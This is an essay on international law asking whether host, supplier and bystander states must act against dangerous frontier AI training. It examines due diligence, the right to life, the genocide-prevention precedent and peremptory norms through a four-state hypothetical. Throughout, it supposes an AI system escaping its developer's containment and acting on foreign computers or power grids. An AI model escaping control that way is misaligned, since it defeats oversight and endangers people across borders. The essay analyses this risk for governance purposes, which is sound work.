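# Do outside states and other third parties have a duty to act on dangerous frontier AI development?

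## Who counts as a bystander, and what a duty to act would mean

States that build no advanced AI could still suffer if another country's systems caused a catastrophe. Whether those states have a duty to act beforehand is an unsettled question of international law and political morality. The question arises because only a few companies in very few countries build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, observed that harm from the misuse or malfunction of such systems is unlikely to stay within the borders of the states that develop them.

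The *host state* is the state that has a frontier developer or its computing in its territory or under its control. A *bystander state* neither hosts nor directs the dangerous development, but knows of it or could know. The definition requires actual or possible knowledge because a government with no means of learning about a training run abroad is a potential victim of it and cannot sensibly be blamed for standing by.

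### What outsiders might have to act on

Most complaints about AI concern products, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or a hiring tool that screens out older applicants. The authorities of the country where this happens can pursue the seller under their own consumer or employment law, so they need no special international duty to act.

The harder cases arise earlier, during training or while a company uses a new system only inside its own laboratory. Someone might use the system to do mass harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon or disabling a power grid, or the system might escape its developer's control and act on other computers without permission. A company can run a model internally for months without offering it abroad, so foreign regulators may never have a product to inspect, even though the system can reach their countries. In Just Security's *Governing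 AI Agents Globally*, staff of the Partnership on AI, a policy organisation, warn that agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, including writing and running code) mostly work online and that their harms easily cross borders.

Baker's comparison of possible controls shows why it matters whether they apply to AI's development or its use. Rules about particular uses, such as the European Union's bans on certain applications, can limit deliberate misuse, but they do much less about a system that malfunctions or slips out of control while doing something the rules permit. Controls on development could address that risk, but states would first have to agree on how capable a system must be before the controls apply.

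After the AI incidents of summer 2026, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomatic platform AI Safety Connect, wrote in *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times) that nine of the twelve leading companies had set thresholds above which a model calls for extra caution. Each company chooses its own threshold. A government that wants to object to a foreign training run must therefore rely on the developer's threshold or set its own, which the developer can easily dispute.

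### Where the development happens

Miailhe gave the United States roughly 75% of global AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%, without naming a source. The American and Chinese figures match data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI. As of May 2025, Epoch AI placed about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in the United States and 15% in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind that dataset, gives the same split for March 2025. A chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts the European Union below 5% and cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. The figures in Miailhe's September 2026 article therefore appear to come from a count made in spring 2025.

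Epoch AI published newer estimates on 27 October 2026, using customs records and domestic production data. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. A Taiwanese press report on the release (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*) put the American share of new computing in the first half of 2026 at 78%.

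China's apparent fall from 15% to 10% may partly reflect the change in method, since one estimate counts clusters and the other tracks chips. The Chinese figures are also the weakest part of the evidence. Federal Reserve staff (2026) cautioned that the Chinese entries in the cluster data cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. Smuggling adds further uncertainty. Epoch estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, were smuggled into China through 2025. Broader measures show a more even split between countries. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reported a Chinese academician's figures of 46% for the United States and 21% for China, apparently for all kinds of computing.

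Computing capacity is only a proxy for frontier development. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that frontier labs use less than half of AI computing. The computing used to train notable models is a more direct measure. In a chart of Epoch's model data from August 2026, the commentator Dror Poleg found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of that computing. Epoch's chip figures place some 18% of computing capacity outside the two countries, so frontier training looks even more concentrated than the hardware.

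A machine's location does not settle who controls it, however. Epoch's list of planned clusters includes a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is to build and operate with several American companies. If an American developer trained a frontier system there, the United Arab Emirates would be a host state by territory, and the United States might be one through its control over the developer. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) found the same split throughout the industry. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese territory hosts four positions, while domestic firms hold one. Liu and Turobov add that neither hosting a position nor being home to the company that holds it establishes government control by itself.

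Some bystander states are *supplier states*, whose firms provide chips, chip-making machines, data centres or other inputs in that supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all AI chips, and two South Korean firms are among the leading makers of the memory they need, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported in La Nación's *Estos son los países que más albergan centros de datos*. Baker considers computing the most practical input for states to control because they can count, track and withhold chips.

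Only 32 countries host data centres suited to advanced AI work, and more than 150 have none, according to an Oxford analysis cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

### Must, may and can

People often conflate whether a bystander state *must* act, whether it *may* act and whether it *can* act. It *must* act if it has a duty to, and if that duty is a legal one, it breaks the law by doing nothing. Whether it *may* act is a question of permission, which mostly arises for measures that would otherwise infringe the host state's rights. Whether it *can* act depends on what it knows and how much bargaining power it has.

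The answers can differ for the same state. A government may be free to stop buying a developer's services even though its hospitals and ministries depend on them. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, shows how common that dependence is. More than three-fifths of the national AI projects it tracks disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Conversely, a supplier state might be able to severely disrupt frontier development even if no rule requires it to.

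These questions affect one another. If a duty depends on a state's means, it will demand more of a powerful state than of a weak one. A duty to act also does not permit every method. In 2007 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court, held that states trying to prevent genocide must still act within international law. A state can also have a moral duty without a legal one. For example, it may be shameful for a rich supplier state to keep quiet about a danger it has discovered, even if no legal rule obliges it to speak.

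### The law in outline

International law comes mainly from treaties, which bind the states that have joined them, and custom, which binds states generally. A customary rule exists where states follow a practice because they accept it as law. No treaty limits the training of frontier systems, so much of the legal argument is about whether existing customary rules cover it.

Lawyers also distinguish rules of conduct from rules about what happens after a breach. A ban on polluting a neighbour's river is a rule of conduct, while the obligation to stop the pollution and pay for the damage arises when someone breaks that ban.

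The main text on the consequences of breaking international law is the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The General Assembly took note of the 59 articles that December. States have never turned them into a treaty, but courts treat many of them as accurate statements of customary law. The Articles contain almost no rules about how states must behave. Anyone who accuses a host state of tolerating reckless AI development therefore has to find the broken rule elsewhere, and can then use the Articles to work out who may complain and what they may demand.

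Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is the first obstacle to holding a state responsible for AI development. A state is responsible for its own organs, for bodies that exercise governmental powers, and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A private laboratory normally falls outside all of these, even if the state taxes and licenses it. Private ownership is now the norm. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of AI computing rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The Just Security article likewise concludes that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state.

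A state can nevertheless break the law by failing to restrain private people. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible because it had a duty to protect the embassy and had done nothing to stop the attackers, even though the Court did not treat the initial attack as Iran's own act. (The Court did treat the occupation as an act of the state once Iran's leaders endorsed it.) Similarly, a host state could be responsible for failing to regulate the laboratory, but only if some rule obliged it to regulate.

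The leading candidate is the *duty to prevent*, the customary rule that a state must take care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm beyond its borders. It falls on the host state. The Just Security article describes the duty's application to AI agents as arguable. The standard of conduct is *due diligence*, which requires the state to use all means reasonably available to prevent the harm but not to guarantee the result, so harm alone does not prove a breach.

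For outside states, the nearest precedent concerns genocide. In its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice held that how much an outside state must do to prevent genocide depends on its *capacity to influence* the people likely to commit it. The Court assessed that capacity partly by the state's distance from the events and the strength of its links with those people.

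Which states may complain of a breach depends on whom the wrongdoer owed the obligation to. An *injured state* is one to which the wrongdoer owed the obligation individually, or which the breach specially affected, and it may claim reparation for itself. An *obligation erga omnes* is one that a state owes to the international community as a whole. If a state breaches such an obligation, any other state may complain and demand that the breach stop, even if it has suffered no harm itself.

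A *peremptory norm* is a rule that no state may depart from, even by treaty. The bans on genocide and aggression are the usual examples. Under Article 41, all states must cooperate through lawful means to end a serious breach of such a norm. This is the closest the Articles come to a general duty on bystanders to act, but nobody has established that careless AI development breaches a peremptory norm.

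*Retorsion* is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as ending aid or refusing trade that no treaty requires. A state needs no prior wrong to justify it. A *countermeasure* is an act, short of force, that would ordinarily be unlawful but that the law excuses because it responds to another state's breach. It must be proportionate and must aim to bring the other state back into compliance. A *third-party countermeasure* is one taken by a state that was not itself injured. The International Law Commission could not agree on whether the law allows these, and it left the question open in Article 54 of its articles on state responsibility.

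### One training run, four states

Suppose a private laboratory in a host state plans a training run, and its own tests suggest it may be unable to contain the resulting system. The host government knows about the tests and lets the run go ahead. Three outside states find out. The first, the machinery state, is home to a firm whose equipment is essential for making advanced chips. The second, the market state, buys a large part of what the laboratory sells. The third, the small state, has no such firm and is not a major customer.

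Any complaint against the host state has to be about its failure to intervene, because the laboratory's decision is not the state's own act. The test results strengthen that complaint because the developer foresaw the harm and, as the Just Security article notes, state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm.

If no treaty obliges the machinery state to permit the sale of its equipment, it can halt exports as retorsion, which requires no legal justification. But the laboratory already has the chips for this run, so an embargo on chipmaking machines would mainly affect later runs. The machinery state might also worry about complicity, since under Article 16 a state that knowingly helps another *state* commit a wrongful act shares responsibility. That charge would be hard to sustain here because the exports help a private laboratory.

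The market state can reduce the laboratory's revenue sooner by shutting out its services, though this would hurt the state's own users somewhat. If a trade agreement obliges the state to admit those services, shutting them out would break the agreement unless an exception applies or the refusal qualifies as a countermeasure. The small state can protest, publish what it knows, ask the United Nations to take up the matter, or sue the host state if that state has accepted a court's jurisdiction. Under a test such as capacity to influence, the small state would have to do less than the other two.

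Countermeasures require a prior breach, and under Article 14 a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. On that reading, the market state would have to wait until the system had escaped. But a state can breach a duty to take precautions even if the event never occurs. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had broken the law by building a road along a border river without first assessing its environmental impact, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. If the host state owes a comparable duty to assess the training run, it could be in breach before the run begins. Even then, the market state might not count as injured, because the danger threatens everyone alike. In that case its response would fall into the category that the Commission left open.

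## The view that existing law already requires states to prevent AI harm

Some lawyers argue that existing law already obliges a host state to regulate a dangerous training run, without a new treaty. They rely on two rules. The duty to prevent protects states from serious harm that starts abroad, and the right to life obliges governments to protect people from foreseeable threats. Courts developed both rules in disputes over smelter fumes, sea mines, rubbish tips and greenhouse gases, so the argument depends on how far judges would extend those decisions to AI.

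### How the duty to prevent developed

The fullest statement of the duty to prevent harm is *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, an advisory opinion that the International Court of Justice delivered on 23 July 2025 at the request of the UN General Assembly. The Court traced the duty to a dispute over a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes had damaged crops and timber across the border in the United States. In 1941 the arbitrators ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes fumes to do serious injury in another country. They also required clear and convincing evidence of the injury, a test suited to damage that had already happened.

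The Court put the idea more broadly in 1949, in a case about two British warships that had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. It held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. The Court said that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. This principle matters for AI because it covers more than pollution.

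In 2010 the Court considered future risks in a case that Argentina brought over pulp mills on the river it shares with Uruguay. It held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to stop activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. A state fails to meet that standard if it lets a risky industrial project go ahead without first assessing the possible effects across the border.

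In its advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that the duty also applies to global environmental problems. Some governments had argued that it covered only direct harm by one country to another. They said climate change was different because it results from the combined emissions of all countries. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and other courts usually give them great weight.

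If an AI system escaped from a known laboratory and caused a disaster, investigators would at least know which government had been responsible for supervising it. In that respect, the disaster would be closer to the smelter's pollution than to climate change. Nobody can trace a flood to one country's power stations, and the Court accepted that the causal link is weaker for climate damage than for local pollution.

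### What due diligence would require of the host state

In the four-state example, the host government allows the training run despite knowing that the laboratory's containment tests went badly. Whether this breaches the duty to prevent depends on the standard of due diligence, which the International Court of Justice set out in several parts.

The duty begins when there is a risk of significant harm, even if none has happened yet. The Court said that states must consider both the probability and the severity of the harm, and that an increase in either calls for more care. A small chance of a catastrophe could therefore require serious precautions. The host government could not defend itself on the grounds that the laboratory had never had an accident.

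The law judges the state's conduct, whatever the outcome. Suppose the host government had ordered independent tests, required stronger containment and sent inspectors. If the system escaped anyway, the government might have broken no rule. If the government had done nothing, it could face a claim even if the system never escaped, because the Court said that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act that causes no damage. Damage matters when another state asks for compensation. The Court's statement helps outside states with the timing problem under Article 14, but it may not remove the problem, since the Court was discussing a harm that was already under way.

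The laboratory's private ownership does not excuse the government either. Several states had argued that they could not be held responsible for the emissions of private companies. The Court replied that due diligence includes regulating those companies, so the wrongful act would be the state's own failure to regulate. It said states need a national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, and must be vigilant enough to make it work. For frontier AI, that would plausibly mean an authority that has the legal power to delay or stop a training run and staff who can interpret the test results. A voluntary promise by the laboratory would probably not count as enforcement.

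A government cannot escape the duty by avoiding information. The International Court of Justice held that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to judge how likely and how serious the harm is, though it made an allowance for states that lack the capacity to obtain such information or act on it. The host government in the example already has the test results, so this requirement matters more for a government that has never asked its laboratories for any. That government would have to start asking, most likely by making companies report dangerous findings.

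Scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction. The Court adopted a passage from a 2011 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, on the duties of states that sponsor deep-seabed mining companies, which says that a state fails in its due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". This part of the standard suits AI best, because experts disagree about whether advanced systems could cause a catastrophe at all. A government could dismiss a speculative essay as implausible, but it would struggle to dismiss failed containment tests run by the developer itself.

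Due diligence also includes procedural duties. A state must assess the risk beforehand, and it must notify and consult other states where that is necessary to work out how to prevent the harm. In the example, a notification might be the only official word the three outside states receive before the run starts. The weakness is that each state decides what its assessment contains. The assessment must take account of the project's nature, size and likely effects, but a host government that wanted a quick approval could still write an undemanding test.

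Finally, more capable states must do more. The Court looked to each state's actual means rather than simply dividing countries into developed and developing ones. A country that can host frontier development has wealth and technical expertise, so it could hardly plead incapacity. In judging adequate care, the Court would also consider current international standards, including non-binding ones and recommended technical practices. This helps with AI, where few binding standards exist.

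### Whether an environmental standard can apply to AI

The main difficulty with this view is that the International Court of Justice described a duty to prevent harm to the environment. An AI system that shut down hospitals in a neighbouring country could kill many people without harming the environment.

The Corfu Channel judgment concerned a minefield, not environmental damage, yet the Court has treated it as a source of the environmental rule. This suggests that the environmental duty may be one application of a wider principle, which could also apply to AI. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities also support this reading, because they define harm to include harm to persons and property. However, they cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. They would clearly cover an explosion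 at a data centre, but might not cover a program that crossed the border through a cable and switched off a power grid.

The Court's use of its earlier judgments also supports this view. In its climate opinion, the Court took its definition of due diligence partly from its 2007 judgment on genocide, and it cited its judgment on the Tehran embassy to support its point about private companies. It could in principle apply the same due diligence standard to AI.

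Claimants could not apply all of the Court's reasoning on climate change to AI. The Court called the climate standard "stringent" because the danger was scientifically beyond dispute, and it relied on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for that finding. There is no comparable agreement about catastrophic AI risk. A careful claimant would therefore leave out the word "stringent" and argue that the host state failed to meet even the ordinary standard, since it knew of a plausible danger and did nothing.

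The most developed objection to borrowing the standard comes from cyber law, the field closest to AI. In *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (Lieber Institute, July 2026), Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, pointed to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in which an international group of experts set out how existing law applies to cyber operations. The experts accepted only a limited duty of due diligence. It does not require states to prevent harmful operations or monitor for them, and it applies only if the harm reaches a high threshold and the state knew or should have known about the operation.

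Jensen warned that governments and campaigners would try to replace this thin duty with the climate standard. States would then have to monitor their networks for possible harm, a practice about which governments and individuals had raised human rights concerns. Private companies carry out most cyber activity, so a duty to supervise them would greatly increase government intrusion. Countries with limited technology might be unable to comply. A duty to notify other states of risky operations would also make espionage and sabotage practically impossible, and Jensen gave the example of Stuxnet, the malicious software planted in Iran's nuclear facilities. He worried that the Court's opinion had made this change to cyber law easier to argue for, though he did not claim that the Court had already changed the law.

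Part of this objection applies less to frontier training. A government looking for hostile traffic may have to inspect the communications of millions of people, whereas supervising a frontier laboratory involves one of a few companies that use very large data centres and doesn't require reading anyone's messages. In that sense a training run is more like a factory than a network. The concern about espionage is also weaker, because a host state can assess a commercial laboratory without disclosing its intelligence operations.

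The example might satisfy two conditions of the thin duty, since the host government has actual knowledge and the possible harm is very serious. The main obstacle is that the thin duty does not require states to prevent harm. If a court classed the danger as a cyber matter, the host state could argue that it had to act only once the escaped system was attacking someone, when it might be too late to stop the system. Much therefore depends on whether judges treat the training run as a hazardous industrial activity or the later attack as a cyber operation, and they could reasonably do either.

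### The right to life

Human rights law protects people from threats of any kind, so it applies whether or not the harm is environmental. Article 6 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights recognises every person's inherent right to life. Governments must not take life arbitrarily and must protect it from others. The duty to protect is the important one here, because human rights treaties bind states and place no direct legal duties on private laboratories.

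The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said in its General Comment 36 of 2018 that states must exercise due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life. It added that a state can violate Article 6 even if nobody dies. General comments carry authority, but governments do not always accept them as binding.

The European Court of Human Rights set a narrower test in *Osman v. United Kingdom* in 1998. A teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy's father dead, and the family said that the police should have prevented it. The court asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person, and whether they then failed to take reasonable steps. It decided that the police had not violated the right to life.

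A claim about a training run would probably fail this test. The host government knows about the danger, but the possible victims include almost everyone, and the harm might come months later or never. A claimant could reply that the court has since accepted that authorities may owe protection to society at large, and has called a risk immediate although it existed long before the disaster. But the risk is still hard to call immediate when nobody has trained the system yet.

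A separate group of European judgments suits an AI laboratory much better than the *Osman* test does, because the obligation they describe does not depend on knowing who will die or when. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip in 1993, which killed 39 people who lived beside it. An expert report had warned the authorities about two years earlier. The court held that a state must regulate dangerous activities of this sort. In a later case about mudslides in Russia, it listed what such regulation covers, including the licensing, operation, security and supervision of the activity. The state must also make operators protect people whom the activity could endanger.

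The comparison has limits, because engineers already understood that rotting waste produces methane and that methane explodes. The claimants also came to court after people had died, so the judges did not have to decide whether the danger was real.

### From precaution to a duty to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that existing law already requires states to regulate the risk that AI could cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The best-known version of the principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 UN environment conference.

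They first distinguish risks that scientists agree on, risks whose likelihood is unclear, and risks whose existence scientists dispute. They place extinction by AI among the disputed risks and argue that the precautionary principle is meant for such cases. The principle developed in environmental law, but they show that states have since written it into agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. They conclude from this that it has become a general principle of international law.

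Druzin and colleagues then use precaution to interpret the right to life. They argue that if governments had to protect people only from proven and immediate dangers, they could ignore the gravest threats until it was too late. They note that General Comment 36 expressly calls for a precautionary approach to environmental degradation and climate change, and that in 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights did the same for serious environmental damage. They extend this reasoning to any grave but uncertain threat to large numbers of people. Under the resulting duty, as in the European court's cases on dangerous activities, the state must keep assessing the risk and must set up laws and authorities to control it. They leave the exact form of regulation to others.

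The Human Rights Committee's 2022 decision on a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia supports their argument less than they suggest. They cite it to show that the right to life covers threats 10 to 15 years away. The Committee did consider such a threat, but it found no violation of Article 6, partly because that period left Australia time to protect the islands. A host state could make the same argument about a distant AI catastrophe, though not easily about a training run planned for next month.

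The legal status of the precautionary principle is also disputed, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge in their notes. Arie Trouwborst, a specialist on the principle, has argued that in general international law it applies only to the environment. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) Appellate Body said in 1998 that the principle still awaited authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. Governments may also read the principle as justifying restrictions on AI without requiring them.

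The climate opinion makes this dispute less important. The International Court of Justice cited the same seabed opinion that the Hong Kong professors rely on and said that the precautionary approach guides states in working out what due diligence requires, though it did not declare precaution a binding rule in itself. A claimant can therefore argue that the host state breached its duty of due diligence by ignoring a plausible danger and need not prove that precaution is a general principle of law. The claimant still has to show that due diligence extends to dangers of this kind.

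Other critics object to the cost of precaution. John McGinnis believes that the benefits of AI are certain and substantial while the danger of extinction is speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that under the Rio Declaration measures must be cost-effective, which means that states should choose the cheapest adequate protection, not that they must prove its benefits exceed its costs. They add that even Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar known for criticising the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety for catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate.

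The reply is convincing for moderate measures, such as independent testing before a dangerous run. It is less convincing for the strongest measure the professors favour, which would bar developers from marketing a system until its possible harmful effects were fully understood. This would reverse the burden of proof by making developers prove their products safe. The professors concede that such a reversal lacks sufficient international support, and the Court declined to read one into the river treaty in the pulp mills case. A duty to assess and supervise has much better legal support than a duty to prohibit.

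### The case against the United States

The argument matters most for the United States, which has most of the world's frontier computing and ratified the covenant in 1992. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, so a claim against China would have to rely on the right to life as a customary rule, which Druzin and colleagues consider binding on every state.

To show a breach of Article 6, a claimant would need to prove that the threat was reasonably foreseeable and that Washington had adequate measures available and did not take them. As evidence of foreseeability, the claimant could cite the White House's 2023 update to its strategic plan for AI research, which listed an existential risk among the long-term dangers and linked it to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with abilities as broad as a human's. American officials could then hardly claim that they had never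 considered the risk. But a general remark in a planning document is weak evidence that a particular training run is dangerous, and a danger the government calls "long-term" fits poorly with the *Osman* test. Failed containment tests, like those in the example, would be far better evidence.

The second element is easier to establish. The United States licenses and inspects many hazardous industries, so it has the means to supervise a few AI laboratories. The duty would require reasonable measures of that sort, but it would not make the United States responsible for every death that AI might contribute to worldwide.

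The United States has long denied that it owes such duties to people abroad. Article 2 of the covenant refers to individuals within a state's territory *and* subject to its jurisdiction, and the United States reads these as two conditions that must both be met. The Human Rights Committee says a state must also protect people in other countries if activities on its territory have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on their lives. When the Committee circulated the draft of General Comment 36, the United States objected to this view and to what the draft said about the conduct of private actors.

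International judges have partly agreed with the Committee. The International Court of Justice has held since 2004 that the covenant applies to a state when it exercises jurisdiction outside its territory, as an occupying army does. That is much narrower than holding that a state exercises jurisdiction over everyone a domestic company might harm, a question the Court declined to settle in its climate opinion. The Inter-American Court went further in 2017 and accepted that states can be responsible when environmental damage originating in their territory harms people abroad, but the United States has never joined the convention that this court interprets.

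The disagreement matters less for the worst dangers. A system that could kill people in Kenya or Peru could presumably also kill people in Ohio, and nobody disputes that the covenant protects people in Ohio. The United States might therefore have to regulate the laboratory to protect its own residents, and the same regulation would protect everyone else. The American position mainly affects who can complain. It would also matter if the danger fell only on foreigners, for instance because the laboratory tested its system on another country's networks.

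Bringing a complaint against the United States would be difficult in any case. It has not ratified the protocol that lets individuals take a case to the Human Rights Committee. It does allow the Committee to hear complaints from other states that have accepted the same procedure, but the Committee can only report and recommend. A finding against the United States would embarrass the government, and domestic campaigners could use it, but it would not stop a developer from training a model.

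### What the same rules ask of a bystander state

Both rules apply to bystander states as well as host states, but impose different obligations on them. The duty to prevent covers activities in a state's own territory or under its jurisdiction or control. None of the three outside states in the example controls the laboratory, so none breaches this duty when the run goes ahead.

Each state must still supervise activity on its own territory. If the market state has a data centre where the laboratory trains part of the system, it becomes a host state for that part and owes the full duty to prevent harm. It would also have to supervise companies on its territory that give the finished system access to power stations or laboratories, if a failure there could harm neighbouring states.

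The machinery state's position is less clear, because exporting equipment happens on its own soil. The International Court of Justice said in its climate opinion that a state may commit a wrongful act through fossil fuel production, exploration licences or subsidies. Coal does its harm when somebody burns it, possibly in another country, so a supplier can apparently breach the duty too. By analogy, the machinery state might have to assess what its exports make possible. The analogy is loose, because burning coal always releases carbon dioxide, whereas the machines that make AI chips also make chips for harmless purposes, and any harm depends on later decisions by a foreign government and a foreign company.

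Even the small state has a duty to act under the right to life. The European court applied the duty to protect life to a natural disaster, so the duty can cover threats from sources the government cannot regulate. A government that learns of the failed containment tests would have to take reasonable steps to protect its own residents. It could prepare hospitals and power companies for an attack on their systems, warn the public and ask the host government for the test results. How much it must do depends on its resources.

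A request to postpone the run might be one of these reasonable steps. But the judgments on rubbish tips and mudslides concerned hazards that a government could reduce with its own laws and officials, so they provide little basis for requiring a government to change another's policy. Neither rule makes the outside states responsible for policing the host, though the Court did recognise a separate duty to cooperate on environmental protection.

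## The view that outside states must act themselves

The duty to prevent and the right to life mostly govern how a state deals with activities and people in its own territory. Some other rules require a state to respond to wrongs that others commit abroad. The case for a duty on outside states builds on five of them: the duty to prevent genocide, the duties that follow a serious breach of a peremptory norm, the ban on helping another state break the law, the promise to "ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions, and the duty to cooperate. Under current law, only the ban on assistance and the duty to cooperate could plausibly apply to frontier AI. The other three show what a new rule might look like. Moral philosophers have also asked who must help when many could, and their answers do not depend on any treaty.

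### The duty to prevent genocide abroad

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys from the Bosnian town of Srebrenica. The Yugoslav government in Belgrade had close political, military and financial links with those forces, and Serbia later answered for that government in court. In February 2007 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide, although it had neither committed the genocide nor been an accomplice to it.

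The duty comes from Article I of the 1948 Genocide Convention, in which the parties undertake to prevent and punish genocide. Because the massacre happened outside Serbia, the Court had to decide what this undertaking requires of a state beyond its own borders. It treated prevention as a separate obligation. A state that refers the matter to the United Nations must still take whatever lawful steps it can.

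The duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. This threshold decided the case. An accomplice must know that genocide is coming or under way, and the ICJ found no proof that the leaders in Belgrade knew of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica. But they knew how deeply the two sides hated each other, and Carl Bildt, the European Union's negotiator, had raised his concerns about the town's people with President Slobodan Milošević on 14 July. The Court concluded that the risk must have been clear to them.

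The test of capacity to influence also counted against Belgrade, which had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other party to the convention. It did nothing and then claimed that it had been powerless. The ICJ rejected this argument, saying that a state breaks the duty even if its efforts would have failed, partly because several states acting together might succeed where one could not. The likely effect of Serbian efforts mattered only for compensation, which the Court refused because nobody had shown that those efforts would have stopped the massacre.

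This reasoning fits the training run in several ways. The three outside states know about the failed containment tests, so they know of a serious risk even though a disaster isn't certain. Each could say that the laboratory would ignore it, but the Court's answer to Serbia would apply. A supplier and a large customer might also achieve together what neither could alone.

However, this duty comes from the Genocide Convention. The ICJ said it was not laying down a rule for every treaty that requires prevention, such as those on torture, attacks on diplomats, the safety of UN personnel and terrorist bombings. It noted that the content of the duty varies with each treaty's wording. It also declined to decide whether states have any general obligation to stop others from violating international law. No treaty commits states to preventing dangerous AI development, so a claimant has no equivalent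 of Article I to rely on.

The Court's reuse of this judgment in its climate opinion does not establish a duty to act, because due diligence determines only how hard a state must try once it has a duty.

The Genocide Convention would apply directly if someone planned to use an AI system to commit genocide. It would not apply directly to a laboratory that was merely careless, because genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group.

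The model's timing rule would also be a bigger problem for AI than it was for Bosnia. Under Article 14, a government that ignored warnings of genocide has done nothing unlawful if no genocide follows. If the same duty applied to AI, courts could rule against bystander states only after a catastrophe, when a judgment would do little good. Critics have also found capacity to influence much vaguer than jurisdiction, the usual test of where a state's duties apply. A government can easily find out where its territory ends, but it may underestimate its influence.

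### Serious breaches of peremptory norms

Under Article 41, states must cooperate against serious breaches of any peremptory norm, meaning breaches that are gross or systematic. Other states must also not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it. In 2001 the International Law Commission was unsure whether the duty to cooperate was already law, but by 2022 it treated the duty as established in its conclusions on peremptory norms.

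The ICJ's *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024*, on Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory, gives the most detailed recent account of outside states' duties. The Court found that presence unlawful and said that other states must distinguish between Israel and the occupied territory in their dealings. They must not conclude treaties with Israel that purport to cover the territory, and their diplomatic missions must not recognise Israel's presence there. They must also avoid trade that may entrench the unlawful presence, and take steps to prevent trade and investment that help to maintain it.

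The judges adopted the general duties of non-recognition and non-assistance by twelve votes to three. The ICJ's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* also records a duty to cooperate with the United Nations in carrying out whatever arrangements the General Assembly and Security Council make to end Israel's presence.

The part on trade is the most useful for AI. It requires governments to look at private business as well as their own conduct, and it concerns the trade's effect rather than the traders' motives. A similar rule for AI could oblige a supplier state to stop sales that sustain an unlawful training programme. Non-recognition would add little, since a laboratory does not ask foreign governments to recognise its model as lawful.

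The obstacle is still that no peremptory norm prohibits dangerous AI development. The Commission's non-exhaustive list of 2022 has eight entries: aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, the basic rules of humanitarian law, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, torture, and the denial of self-determination. All of them concern deliberate oppression or violence. The Commission came closer to including dangerous technology in its 1976 draft, which named massive pollution of the atmosphere or the seas as a possible "international crime" of a state, but it abandoned that whole category before 2001. A new peremptory norm would need acceptance from a very large and representative majority of states, and states have not yet agreed even to an ordinary ban on dangerous AI development.

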